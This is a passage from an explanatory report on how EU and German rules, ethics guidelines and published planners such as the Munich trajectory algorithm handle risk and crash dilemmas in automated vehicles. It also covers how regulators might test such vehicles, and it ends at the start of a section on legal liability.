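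If both the traffic rule and the priority for human life carry over, the priority for life presumably takes precedence. An engineer reading the rules literally could then argue that the car may break the traffic rule because this lowers expected deaths from 1.2 to 0.9. On that reading, the car would drive at a person standing where pedestrians are supposed to be safe. Few officials can have intended this, but the wording allows it.

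German law has a similar problem. The Act requires a driverless vehicle to be able to follow traffic rules by itself, and Nolte and colleagues point out that, if this requirement is read literally, a vehicle could lose its permit after one violation. Germany's road traffic regulations also contain a general duty of care and consideration, which leaves human drivers some room for judgement. Courts often decide whether the duty applies in a particular situation, so a developer who relies on it takes a legal risk.

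### May the car know how old you are?

The planner in the example used an average risk of 0.5 for each pedestrian. Suppose instead that its injury model accounts for how frailty varies with age, and that the law bars the vehicle from the pavement.

| Pedestrians | Risk for each | Expected deaths if the car brakes | Expected deaths at the wall | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three people in their eighties | 0.7 | 2.1 | 1.2 | Wall |
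| Three students | 0.35 | 1.05 | 1.2 | Brake |
| Age ignored | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | Wall |

The software weights every life equally in all three rows, but the car that uses age spares the older pedestrians and hits the students. This is legal under a narrow interpretation of the ban on personal characteristics, which covers only how lives are weighted, because the software used age only to make a prediction. Under a broad interpretation, age must not affect the result at all, so the car must hit the wall to spare the students, even though an accurate model would predict fewer deaths from braking.

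The EU regulation makes the choice harder by adding that the car should consider road users' vulnerability. Monash University's *Safety assurance system for automated vehicles submission*, sent to Australia's National Transport Commission, warned that protecting vulnerable road users may require discriminating by vulnerability, sometimes to the passengers' disadvantage.

One interpretation reconciles the two EU clauses fairly well. Elsewhere the regulation lists pedestrians and cyclists as examples of vulnerable road users, so "vulnerability" could refer to how someone is travelling and not to their age or health. The ban also uses "shall", while the vulnerability clause uses only "should", which suggests that the ban takes precedence if they conflict. On this interpretation, a car may be programmed to assume that a pedestrian would suffer more than a motorist in the same collision, but it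 must treat all pedestrians as equally fragile. The regulation doesn't state this explicitly, and a manufacturer with a good injury model would have reason to argue for the narrow interpretation.

A car can also treat people unequally without identifying their personal characteristics. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, explains that current systems cannot reliably detect age or gender, but that children are harder for sensors to pick up because they are small. A car could therefore detect a child half a second late without applying any forbidden weight. Hölzer wants policymakers to decide how much of this unequal treatment is acceptable, since engineers can reduce it but not eliminate it.

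### What "not subordinated" means

The ban on "subordinating" people outside the vehicle to its occupants sets a minimum weight for outsiders but no maximum.

The Ethics Commission used almost the same phrase for the reverse case, writing that protecting oneself is "not per se subordinate" to protecting innocent parties. If neither group may rank below the other, their weights must be equal. That is probably the best interpretation of the German rules taken together, but it depends on a non-binding report. It also directs the car at the bystander when the equally weighted risks are added together.

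Braking looks suspicious under this clause, but a car can brake without favoring its occupants. If the pavement is off limits, a car that adds up risks will brake only if it counts an occupant's death at least 1.25 times as heavily as a pedestrian's (1.25 × 1.2 = 1.5), as it would if its maker had put customers first. A car that follows Leben's rule also brakes, though it gives no preference to anyone, and so does a car that never steers out of its lane.

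An examiner could tell some of these designs apart by repeating the emergency in simulation and making the wall softer each time. The next table shows how low the occupant's risk must be for each car to hit the wall instead of braking.

| Design, with the pavement excluded | Takes the wall when each occupant's risk is below |
|---|---|
| Adds up risks, equal weights | 0.75 |
| Keeps the highest individual risk low | 0.5 |
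| Adds up risks, occupants count double | 0.375 |
| Always brakes in lane | Never |

If the regulation required risks to be added up, any car that held out below 0.75 would fail, and an official could run the test in an afternoon. Without that requirement, the maker of the second car in the table has a reasonable defence. Even the maker of the last car has some defence, because it never compared occupants with pedestrians. Lawmakers could make the clause checkable by defining how risks are to be combined.

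### The case for simply braking

Hölzer argues that braking should be the default in crash scenarios. He points to UN Regulation No. 157 on lane-keeping systems, which allows an evasive manoeuvre only if it meets three conditions:

- It is at least as safe for the occupants and other road users as braking.
- It does not cause a collision with another vehicle or road user in the car's predicted path.
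- It does not force a vehicle in the target lane to brake unmanageably hard.

In his view the German Act implies something similar. Swerving doesn't count as reducing harm unless the car can predict the result well enough, and people react unpredictably when a car leaves its lane. If the car leaves the road, the surface may change, and the car may roll over or hit something its sensors missed.

The example partly supports him. If the pedestrians' real risk after braking is 0.4 instead of 0.5, braking causes 1.2 expected deaths, the same as swerving into the wall. If the sensors report three people but only two are there, braking causes 1.0 expected deaths, fewer than swerving. Hölzer notes that current systems can't always count people accurately. Small errors can therefore remove the advantage of swerving, at least in a case this close.

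The UN conditions don't settle the example either. They exclude the pavement, because the car would hit the bystander, but they may or may not exclude the wall. Steering into the wall results in 1.2 expected deaths, compared with 1.5 for braking, but it is more dangerous for the occupants. The phrase "occupants and other road users" could mean both groups combined or each group separately.

Hölzer works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, though he wrote the article as a doctoral candidate and states that the views are his own. A braking default would suit manufacturers because it is simple to build and rarely requires a car to endanger their customers. This doesn't make his argument wrong, but it does mean that regulators who adopt the default should decide openly that pedestrians in the lane will bear the remaining risk.

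### Who is not involved?

The Ethics Commission's rule against sacrificing non-involved parties still matters to anyone who uses its report as guidance. Each possible definition of "non-involved parties" rules out different paths in the example.

| Who counts as non-involved | Paths that the rule excludes | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| The bystander | Pavement | Wall or braking |
| The bystander and the pedestrians | Pavement and braking | Wall |
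| The bystander and the passengers of a robotaxi | Pavement and wall | Braking |
| Everybody | All three | Nothing |

The second row causes further trouble because the commission also held that occupants need not sacrifice themselves. If the pedestrians are crossing at a green light, they have a strong claim to be non-involved, so braking is forbidden. That leaves only the wall, which the occupants may refuse. A judge can deal with such a contradiction by deciding which principle matters more in that case. Software with no permitted path has to use a fallback, most likely braking, which an engineer would have chosen without guidance from the commission.

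An engineer would also need data that cars rarely have. Whether someone took part in creating a risk depends on earlier events, such as who stepped out first or whether the light was green. The car may be able to reconstruct these events for the pedestrians in front of it, but it is unlikely to do so for someone who comes into view half a second before the crash.

### How small a risk beats how large a bill?

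The rule that human life comes before property is clear when a car must hit either a pedestrian or a parked van, but less clear when the risk to life is very small. Suppose that braking normally leaves a one-in-a-million chance of killing a pedestrian further along the road, and that the car could remove this risk by ramming a van and doing €30,000 worth of damage.

Under a strict ranking, the car rams the van, because any reduction in the risk to life outranks any amount of property damage. Here that means spending €30 billion for each life saved. If lawmakers instead set a price of, say, €3 million for each expected death, the car would ram the van only when doing so lowered the risk of death by more than 1 percentage point. The two amounts differ by a factor of 10,000, yet the phrase "highest priority" is compatible with the strict ranking and perhaps also with the set price.

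The German Act's clause on the importance of different interests applies when *harm* to one or another is unavoidable, while its clause on personal characteristics refers to *endangerment*. On that wording, an engineer could argue that a one-in-a-million risk is not yet harm, so the first clause's ranking of interests doesn't apply. But extending that argument would exclude every risk short of near certainty, including the pedestrians' 50 per cent.

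The decree's standard, the risk typical of local traffic, would be a better threshold. But officials use it to approve operating areas, so they would first have to convert it from a risk per hour or per kilometre into a limit for a single manoeuvre.

### What gets added in translation

In *Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games*, a paper on dilemmas that several agents may face together, Naumov and Yew (2021) translate the German property rule into formal logic. They describe the rule as requiring a car to choose property damage over a human death. For each action, they count the people it is guaranteed to kill beyond the unavoidable minimum. If a car has four options that are certain to kill 5, 9, 5 and 7 people, the counts are 0, 4, 0 and 2, and the rule permits only the two options with a count of 0.

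The original rule ranks people above property. The formal version also ranks five deaths as better than nine, which is hard to reconcile with the commission's ban on offsetting victims. A formal rule needs a number, and the number of deaths is the obvious choice, so even a careful translation can introduce the disputed principle that fewer deaths are better. Any company that translates the rule could make a similar change.

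The word "guaranteed" also changes the rule. In the example with the wall, no path is certain to kill anyone, so every path has a penalty of zero and the car may take any of them.

Naumov and Yew also show that a rule's meaning can change when cars decide together. In their example, two cars are heading for four pedestrians stranded on a busy highway. Each car can go straight, pull left, or pull right into a bus. If both go straight or both pull left, the pedestrians die. If one goes straight and the other pulls left, the cars collide head-on.

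Naumov and Yew analyse this case using the Mercedes safety manager's remark about saving the person in the car first. Under that policy, a Mercedes would never pull into the bus, because that is sure to kill its own passengers. It may pull left, because whether it then crashes head-on depends on what the other car does. Suppose both cars are Mercedes and coordinate. If the policy binds each car separately, it still allows them to collide head-on. If it binds them jointly, it forbids that collision, and the pedestrians die whichever permitted option the cars take. Naumov and Yew think the policy was meant for single cars, because a fleet following it jointly might sacrifice a passenger in one Mercedes to save two in another.

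Their version of the German rule has the same problem. Suppose each car carries one person, and hitting a bus kills one person on it. Whatever a single car does, only two deaths are certain, because the other car might still spare the rest. All its options therefore have zero cost, and both cars may drive straight on and kill four pedestrians. If the rule applies to the pair, they must choose one of the crashes that kills two people. The EU and German clauses are written for one vehicle at a time, so they do not specify what cars that coordinate by radio must do.

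### Rules for readers, not for code

The most thorough criticism of the wording comes from Leon Sütfeld, Joshua Bronson and Lando Kirchmair, in *Automated Vehicle Regulation Needs to Speak to Code, not to Humans* (2025). They constructed three traffic scenarios in which ethical, legal and practical claims conflict, and analysed how a vehicle should behave in each under EU and German rules. They found the rules incomplete and exceptionally vague. The rules also don't account for the fact that a planner works with imprecise information about its surroundings and probabilistic predictions.

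Bronson and co-authors conclude that the rules "fail to guide or limit automated vehicle behavior in any meaningful way". They want regulators rather than manufacturers to translate the rules into numbers, as Kirchmair had already argued on his own.

The worked example supports them on guidance, since the binding clauses allow all three paths. But their conclusion about limits goes too far. A manufacturer may not program its cars to prefer younger victims, count its customers double or protect a van at a pedestrian's expense. These limits exclude designs that some buyers might well have wanted.

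Their point about imprecise perception is harder to answer, because value judgements enter before the planner starts. *What Should AI See?* (Chan, Dardashti and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a neural network that rates part of a camera image as 60 per cent likely to be street and 40 per cent likely to be a dog. The standard method picks the more likely label, which is "street". If mistaking a dog for street counts as twice as bad as the reverse, the expected loss is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 for "street" and 0.6 for "dog", so minimising expected loss changes the label to "dog".

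Suppose the network assigns a 40 per cent probability that a shape on the pavement is a person. The standard method treats the pavement as empty, so the swerve appears harmless. A system that keeps the probability would calculate 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 expected deaths, still the lowest of the three scores. A rule against hitting bystanders would matter here only if it specified how probable a bystander's presence must be for the rule to apply, and no official text does.

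Chan and colleagues asked the public to set these costs and collected 5,045 proposals between June 2019 and November 2020. People who judged as passengers gave significantly different answers from people who judged as outsiders. If a manufacturer used the passengers' answers, its cars might overlook more pedestrians and so favour its customers, even with equal weights in the planner. An examiner who checked only those weights would miss the problem. The study covered only cameras, which a real car can check against radar and lidar. Chan and colleagues found no explicit mention of the problem in the recommendations of the German, European or international ethics commissions.

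### In defence of open rules

Lawmakers also have good reasons to avoid precision. A mistake in a precise rule is repeated in every car that follows it. Suppose the law required cars to brake in their lane, and a hedge stood in place of the wall, giving each occupant only a 2 per cent chance of dying. Braking in the lane would cause 1.5 expected deaths, compared with 0.04 for steering into the hedge. A general duty to reduce harm would let the car steer into the hedge, and would let later models do better as sensors improve. Nolte and colleagues, who want clearer terms, also warn that overregulation could put manufacturers at a disadvantage.

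The Ethics Commission expected people to work out the details over time. The BMVI report recommends an agency to study real crashes, and guidance for programming that is developed as transparently as possible and reviewed by an independent body. It also proposes that a neutral body keep a catalogue of scenarios that experts could use to develop universal standards and acceptance tests. German lawmakers have also scheduled repeated evaluations of the legislation until 2030.

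Lawyers can work out much of what vague rules require. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) treats a traffic scenario as a legal case and analyses it in the four steps lawyers use, drawing on statutes and legal commentaries. This shows engineers which legal source each required behaviour comes from. The analysis comes before system design and does not cover scenarios with specific speeds and distances.

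*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) went further with the German rules for dual carriageways. The researchers found gaps in the legal definitions and used recordings of real traffic to make the terms more precise step by step. They also found that human drivers break the formalised rules to varying degrees. This method suits a term like "safe distance", because recordings can show how thousands of drivers interpret it, but there are no comparable recordings of drivers choosing between hitting three pedestrians and hitting a wall.

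Technical standards could settle how to calculate the numbers in the example by fixing an injury scale, the certainty needed to treat a shape as a person, and how small a risk to life must be before property damage counts. Courts or official guidance could settle whether an injury model may use age and whether "not subordinated" means equal weights, since both questions are about what words already in the law mean.

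For this to work, the law has to refer to the right standards. At junctions, the German decree requires a time to collision of more than 3 seconds. A manufacturer that departs from this must carry out a state-of-the-art safety evaluation, and the decree presumes that following ISO 26262 is sufficient. But ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, as Nolte and colleagues point out. The relevant standard is ISO 21448, because a car can pull out into too small a gap even when every component is working.

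The statutes contain no wording on whether three pedestrians outweigh one bystander, so interpreting them cannot settle the question. A standards committee could answer it, as ISO did when it suggested that cars protect the larger group, but a private body would then have decided something that parliament chose to leave out. Courts are not well placed to decide it either, because they judge one crash at a time, after the event.

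To learn from experience, regulators also need a record of what manufacturers chose. Under the EU regulation, each manufacturer defines the acceptance criteria for its own system, taking account of any available data on accidents and careful human driving. The application form has entries for these criteria and for "specifications in emergency operation". A manufacturer could use them to state how its cars divide risk, but the form doesn't require this. Nolte and colleagues recommend wording that encourages developers to document their reasons for each trade-off. Officials could then compare companies' interpretations of the same clause before deciding which to make binding.

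## How have engineers turned ethical principles into driving software?

Some engineers have supplied the missing numbers themselves. In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) of the Technical University of Munich built a trajectory planner on the European expert group's idea that a crash dilemma is an extreme case of ordinary risk management. Their planner, whose code anyone can download, shows how many decisions engineers must make to turn a principle into driving software.

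### The Munich planner

The planner repeats four steps throughout a trip:

1. It generates many possible paths and estimates the risk that each one creates for every road user nearby.
2. It sorts the paths into four levels of validity, partly by whether the risk exceeds a fixed maximum.
3. It scores the paths in the best level that contains any.
4. It follows the path with the lowest score until the next step, when it plans again.

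Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would cause. A neural network predicts each road user's most likely path, with a bell-shaped spread of other possible positions around it. The planner then gets the probability of a collision by calculating how likely the car is to overlap with that road user at each moment.

The harm estimate starts from how abruptly a collision changes each party's speed:

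$$\Delta v_A = \frac{m_B\,u}{m_A + m_B} \qquad\text{where}\qquad u^2 = v_A^2 + v_B^2 - 2\cos(\alpha)\,v_A v_B$$

Here *m* is mass, *v* is speed, *α* is the angle between the directions in which A and B are travelling, and *u* is the speed at which they meet. If a 1,500-kilogram car hits a standing 80-kilogram pedestrian at 36 km/h, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 34 km/h and the car's by about 2 km/h. An S-shaped curve turns this change into a harm value between 0 and 1:

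$$H = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}} \qquad\text{with}\qquad z = c_1\,\Delta v + c_{\text{area}} - c_0$$

Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the constants to American crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. The constant *c*<sub>area</sub> depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact. *H* corresponds to the probability of an injury that doctors grade as serious or worse. A broken thigh bone and a death both count, so the planner does not distinguish between them. The researchers chose not to rank death against lifelong disability and left out age and sex.

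### Five principles as formulas

Four of the planner's five ethical principles enter the score. The planner combines them as

$$J = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - w_B J_R$$

with

$$J_B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i R_i \qquad J_E = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}|R_i - R_j|$$

$$J_M = \left(\max_i H_i\right)^{\gamma} \qquad J_R = \sum_i r_i R_i$$

*R<sub>i</sub>* is the highest risk that road user *i* faces at any point along the path, *n* is the number of road users, and each *w* is a weight.

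- *J<sub>B</sub>* is the average risk, so lowering it lowers the total.
- *J<sub>E</sub>* is the average difference in risk between any two road users. It penalises paths that load the risk onto a few people.
- *J<sub>M</sub>* gives priority to the worst-off by looking only at the most severe harm that anyone could suffer.
- *J<sub>R</sub>* is a discount for responsibility. The more responsible someone is for the danger, the higher *r<sub>i</sub>* and the less that person's risk counts. It always stays below 1, so nobody's risk drops out entirely.

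The fifth principle, maximum acceptable risk, sets a limit that the planner may exceed only if no path stays within it. In one illustration, overtaking a cyclist would exceed the limit, so the car stays behind. While acceptable paths exist, the planner also scores them on comfort and travel time, so a passenger's time can still outweigh a small risk to a stranger. When no acceptable path is left, the planner scores paths on risk alone.

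Each formula has side effects. *J<sub>M</sub>* leaves out probability, so a terrible injury counts the same whether it is very unlikely or almost certain. The exponent *γ* shrinks the term but doesn't correct this omission.

*J<sub>E</sub>*, the equality term, can favour a path that makes someone worse off and benefits nobody. Suppose one path gives two people risks of 0.1 and 0.3, another gives both 0.3, and the worst possible injury is the same on each. If average risk and the difference between the two risks have equal weight, the first path scores 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 and the second scores 0.3 + 0 = 0.3. The car takes the second path because its score is lower, even though it triples one person's risk. Philosophers call this levelling down. In this example, a designer can prevent it by giving average risk more than twice the weight of equality.

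Geisslinger and colleagues wanted to ensure that the car never tries to raise a responsible person's risk for no benefit. However, the formula in their 2022 paper divides the total risk by *n* but not the responsibility discount. With five road users and an *r* of 0.5, a careless pedestrian's risk would have a combined weight of 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 in these two terms, so the score would improve as he got into more danger. This is presumably a misprint, since dividing the discount by *n* as well removes the problem, but an examiner would still have to check the code.

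### What the weights decide

The earlier example of the car rounding a bend shows how much the weights matter. The car could brake and hit three pedestrians, swerve into a bystander, or hit a wall and endanger its two occupants. This calculation treats each person as a separate road user and each collision as certain. It uses the earlier chances of death as harm values, sets *γ* to 1 and leaves out responsibility.

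| Manoeuvre | Total risk | Equality | Worst-off | Score, equal weights | Score, total risk × 3 | Score, total risk × 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.50 | **1.05** | 1.55 | 2.30 |
| Swerve onto the pavement | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 1.35 | 1.65 | **2.10** |
| Steer into the wall | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 1.12 | **1.52** | 2.12 |

One weight determines whether the car brakes, hits the wall or hits the bystander. A law that required manufacturers to use all these principles but did not fix the weights would therefore permit all three outcomes.

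Official guidance settled some of the planner's design, but the researchers had to supply most of the quantities.

| Part of the planner | What official guidance supplied | What the researchers supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Dilemmas are part of general risk management | A score for every path at every step |
| Harm | People come before property; personal characteristics don't count | Serious injury as the unit, estimated from mass, speed, angle and point of impact |
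| Fairness | Vulnerable road users should get a similar level of protection | Three formulas, with equal weights for testing |
| Limit | Safety is the highest objective | A maximum acceptable risk, with no value attached |
| Responsibility | A general call for a "culture of responsibility" | A discount on the risk of people who cause danger |

The last row has the weakest official support, because the European group did not recommend giving careless people less protection. Under the Munich formula, a child who runs into the road from between parked cars could lose some protection for breaking a traffic rule. Heavy vehicles also get slightly less protection because they bring more danger onto the road, which partly works in the child's favour. Geisslinger and colleagues concede that a planner can't tell a careless pedestrian from one who is running for his life. They leave the size of the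 reduction to further research and the weights to public agreement.

### Results in simulation

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios from the United States, Europe and China. Some were recordings of real traffic, and others were dangerous situations built by hand. The researchers compared the planner with a "selfish" one that minimised only the car's own risk and a "standard" one that ignored risk. They switched off the responsibility discount because the simulated road users didn't react to the car.

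Among the 100 highest risks for each group, both planners that considered risk produced lower risks than the standard planner for everybody. The ethical planner exposed the car to about the same risk as the selfish planner did, but exposed other road users, particularly pedestrians and cyclists, to much less. Pedestrians and cyclists still had the highest risks because a collision hurts them more.

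Part of this result was almost guaranteed, since the ethical planner minimises the same risk estimates that the researchers then used to judge it. The simulated crashes are a somewhat more independent check, and they showed a smaller advantage. For other road users as a whole, the ethical and selfish planners caused similar harm. The researchers attribute this to errors in the risk model and the small number of crashes. When the study came out in a journal in 2023, TUM (2023) announced that road tests on a research vehicle would follow.

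Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) replied to the study in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, critics think the planner takes some principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose one another. The principles do conflict in the bend example, where minimising total risk favours the pavement and giving priority to the worst-off favours braking. A weighted sum always produces an answer, but the answer depends on the weights rather than the principles.

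Tolksdorf and colleagues add that the Munich planner wrongly treats risk as the same from everyone's point of view. Their criticism is unfair on severity, because the speed-change formula gives the pedestrian and the car very different values, but it is right about uncertainty. The planner may have the car's exact path, while a cyclist in front, who can't see the car, doesn't know where it is about to go. In their simulations, a planner that considered only other people's risk did worst overall. It put its own vehicle in much more danger than a planner that counted everybody's risk, without consistently making others safer.

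### A rule that protects bystanders

Chris Gerdes, an engineer at Stanford, and collaborators at Ford took a different approach that doesn't require estimating injuries. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) starts from American traffic law, which requires every driver to take reasonable care towards other road users. It ranks keeping this duty of care to everybody first, avoiding harm second, and obeying the traffic code third. A car may not breach its duty to one person to resolve a conflict with another.

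To program this, they draw three boundaries around the car. The outermost protects the comfort of the ride. The middle one is the smallest distance that still counts as reasonable care, given the speeds, the road surface and the type of road user. The innermost is contact, plus a margin for sensor error. Whoever is about to cross the contact boundary is the "imminent hazard", and the planner then works down a list:

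1. Avoid the collision, keep a proper distance from everyone and obey the traffic code.
2. If that is impossible, come closer to the imminent hazard than the proper distance, but to nobody else.
3. If the car would still crash, break a traffic rule to avoid the collision, again without coming too close to anyone else.
4. If no such path exists, brake and steer as hard as possible to soften the impact, while keeping a proper distance from everyone else.

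Their main example is a pedestrian who steps in front of the car on a road with a double yellow line. If the oncoming lane is empty, the car crosses the line. If another vehicle is coming, the car stays in its lane, brakes and hits the pedestrian.

This rule is much easier to program than the German Ethics Commission's ban on sacrificing non-involved parties. The planner only has to identify whose path is about to meet the car's, not who created the risk. At the bend, it would brake towards the three pedestrians. It would do the same if there were ten, because the rule doesn't depend on the number of people at risk.

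The rule proposed by D'Amato and colleagues also ignores severity. They define harm as any collision and conclude that a car should never create a second collision to escape the first. Read literally, this would stop a car from scraping a parked van to avoid killing a pedestrian, even though German law requires the car to scrape the van. An exception for property would be easy to add, but it would need some judgement about the people inside the car and the van.

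The rule also makes the middle boundary the ethics setting. Suppose the car can avoid a pedestrian only by passing 80 centimetres from an oncoming car. If reasonable care requires a gap of at least 50 centimetres, the car swerves and nobody gets hurt, but if it requires a metre, the car hits the pedestrian. D'Amato and colleagues warn against overly cautious boundaries but publish no distances. They offer only worked examples, with no simulation or road test, so their claim that the principles are "straightforward to implement" remains a prediction.

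### Learning from penalties

In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) trained a planner by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties. They reused the Munich formulas for total risk, equality and the worst-off, but combined them into a separate score that the planner had to keep below a limit while it learned to drive. A conventional controller turned the planner's decisions into steering and braking.

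The researchers trained the planner on 1,300 traffic scenes that Waymo recorded in American cities and tested it on 75 others. The table gives average risk scores under the strictest limit.

| Planner | Whose risk counted in training | Risk to the car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nobody's, beyond ordinary crash penalties | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Full system | The car's | 0.041 | 0.099 |
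| Full system | Everyone's | 0.029 | 0.071 |
| Same system without memory of earlier moments | The car's | 0.044 | 0.158 |
| Same system without memory of earlier moments | Everyone's | 0.046 | 0.213 |

Li and Okhrin stress that the full system made its own car safer by considering everyone. This held under two of their three limits, but under the loosest, the selfish version had the lower risk to its own car, 0.025 against 0.031. The scores also varied widely, and the reported spread for risk to others was about as large as the average, so small differences mean little.

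The bottom two rows matter more to a regulator because they show that, without its memory, the planner trained to account for everyone's risk put others at greater risk than the one trained to account for only its own. A manufacturer could therefore truthfully declare an ethical training objective and still sell a car that fails to meet it. Emergencies are part of the problem because they are so rare that the cost was close to zero during most of the training. The researchers had to replay the dangerous moments more often before the planner learned to stay within the limit.

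The ordinary rewards also contain ethical choices, because they influence what a learned planner does. The software gained 25 points for reaching its destination. It lost 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, the same penalty as for leaving the road. The researchers chose these figures to make the training work and don't defend them as a measure of the relative value of a life.

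The conditions were also easier than in real driving. Li and Okhrin assumed that the car perceived its surroundings reliably. They calculated the risk to pedestrians and cyclists from the paths those people later took, with some random error added, whereas a car on the road has to predict those paths.

### Stuck behind a cyclist

In one recorded scene, a cyclist rode ahead of the car on a two-lane road with heavy oncoming traffic. The standard planner tried to squeeze past, while the full ethical system stayed behind. But staying behind is harder to justify when the other lane is empty and only a painted line forbids overtaking.

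Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, asked 18 experts, 12 from universities and 6 from industry, what they expected to happen in one such scenario and why. A car carrying a passenger who has an important meeting comes up behind a cyclist riding at half the car's speed. The road has solid double yellow lines, and the oncoming lane is empty.

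From the interviews, the researchers identified 13 categories of reasons that should inform a car's manoeuvres. The experts consistently put safety first, treated traffic rules flexibly depending on the situation, and weighed efficiency, comfort and public acceptance against one another. Suryana and colleagues therefore propose that a car may depart from the letter of the law when strict obedience would undermine more important values and the car can justify the departure.

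D'Amato and colleagues would generally keep the car behind the cyclist, because no collision is imminent and the line is explicit. They want a company that dislikes a traffic rule to raise it with regulators. This approach is slower for the passenger but easier to check, since an examiner can see whether a car crossed a line but not whether crossing was justified. The interviews covered only eighteen people, many of whom the researchers found through their own contacts, so they can't show which approach the public would prefer. They do show that experts don't treat traffic law as an absolute limit, although planning software needs exact conditions for when a car may break it.

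### What the car doesn't know

All these planners depend on accurate information about the car's surroundings. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Chu et al., 2026) identifies errors in perceiving and classifying objects as the main type of technical failure in American crash and test reports. It also describes how the Uber test vehicle in Tempe detected Elaine Herzberg about six seconds before it hit her, but kept changing its classification between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown".

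In a planner like the Munich one, each change of label would also have altered the ethical calculation. The harm formula uses different constants for someone inside a vehicle and someone on foot, so Herzberg's predicted injury would have risen and fallen with the label. Geisslinger and colleagues modelled only the uncertainty about where other people will go, leaving out errors in detecting them and in controlling the car.

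Injury prediction is weak even when detection works. The Munich formula does not account for a pedestrian's age, how they will fall or what they will hit. Adding detail would make it more accurate but could create perverse results. D'Amato and colleagues repeat a warning by Patrick Lin that a car which strictly minimises harm would steer towards cyclists with helmets, because they are more likely to survive. Leaving helmets out avoids punishing people for being careful, but it means using predictions that the designers know are wrong.

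The planner also has to detect when a crash has become unavoidable. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) describes two errors: the car can treat a crash as unavoidable too early and start preparing for an impact it could still have avoided, or do so too late and lose time it needed to make the impact less severe. The rules of D'Amato and colleagues have a similar weakness, because a false alarm about an imminent collision would permit the car to break traffic law unnecessarily.

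### Planners with no formula to read

An official could look up the weights in the Munich planner. A model that learns to drive end to end, from camera images to steering and braking, has no equivalent settings, so the manufacturer's engineers could not carry out a regulator's order to triple the weight on total risk.

Engineers could still influence the result by changing the training examples or the penalties, but the memory experiment by Li and Okhrin shows that this can be unreliable. Copying good human drivers doesn't solve the problem either, because recordings of ordinary traffic contain hardly any crash dilemmas. The network's behavior in a dilemma is therefore a by-product of what it learned from other situations.

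A more promising option is to put explicit rules in a separate checking layer like Waymo's. The distances proposed by D'Amato and colleagues would suit such a layer, because it could reject any path that passes too close to a bystander without analysing how the network produced it. The network would still choose among the remaining paths. If the layer rejected every path, the car would need a fallback, which in a crash dilemma would be the ethics setting.

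Goodall anticipated part of this difficulty in 2014, when he proposed that engineers begin with explicit rules, later let software learn ethics, and finally require it to explain its decisions in ordinary language. Such explanations would help investigators after a crash, but a network can produce a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it chose the car's path. Examiners would therefore have to test the explanation against the car's behaviour.

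### What developers have disclosed

Developers have published more about keeping a safe distance than about whom their vehicles would protect in a crash. The best-known example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules from the driving-technology company Mobileye. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) defines distances and responses that would prevent all collisions if everyone followed them. When another road user breaks the rules, the car should make its "best effort" to avoid a crash without causing another. Nvidia has published a similar scheme, and Motional has published a method for ranking traffic rules.

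In an interview for Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), Gerdes said that manufacturers generally reject choosing victims by adding up lives, and would say that they program cars to be safe. He thinks this is fair, but that it is equally fair to ask what the car would do. He added that Ford was using his group's work to develop requirements for automated vehicles. This is a clearer sign of priorities than most, but it doesn't show what any car on the road does.

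The Mercedes safety manager's remark about saving the person in the car was perhaps the plainest statement from a manufacturer, but the company disowned it. Waymo's figures on the Santa Monica crash do not show how its car would have weighed the girl's safety against the crossing guard's.

### What a regulator could measure

Without seeing the software, regulators can learn how a fleet divides risk on ordinary trips. They could measure how much room each company's cars leave when they pass cyclists and how fast they drive beside parked vehicles, then compare companies on the same streets.

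Emergencies should be tested in simulation, with the company's real software driving. An examiner could run the pedestrian example of D'Amato and colleagues with and without an oncoming vehicle and check whether the car ever swerves into that vehicle. The examiner would first have to determine which crashes a good system could have prevented, to avoid mistaking poor driving for an ethical choice. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) offers one way to do this, which also covers scenarios missing from the recorded driving data.

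Examiners need to run each scenario many times because small changes in the sensor readings can alter the outcome. They need about 400 runs of each car to distinguish reliably between one that spares the pedestrian in 60 per cent of runs and one that does so in 50 per cent. That many runs is practical in simulation but not on a test track. The tests also need repeating after a software update, which may change the car's behaviour, and *Formal Certification Methods* lists the cost of checking each update among the main obstacles to certification.

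External tests are least useful for finding the cause of a car's behavior. If a car hits cyclists more often than pedestrians in otherwise identical emergencies, its planner may give cyclists less weight, or its cameras may detect them a quarter of a second later. The manufacturer would fix the first fault by changing the planner and the second by improving the sensors. To tell which fault is present, an official needs the car's internal record of when it detected the cyclist and which other paths it evaluated.

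## What are the legal consequences of an unclear rule?

Lawyers could also use a record of the paths a car rejected to prove that other paths were available. Suppose the car in the earlier example rounds the bend, swerves onto the pavement and kills the bystander, while the three pedestrians in its lane escape unhurt. The software worked as designed, and no German or EU rule clearly required or prohibited the swerve. The bystander's family, a prosecutor and the approval authority would therefore have to rely on more general law, much of which courts developed for people with a second or two to react.

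### The motorist and the railway official

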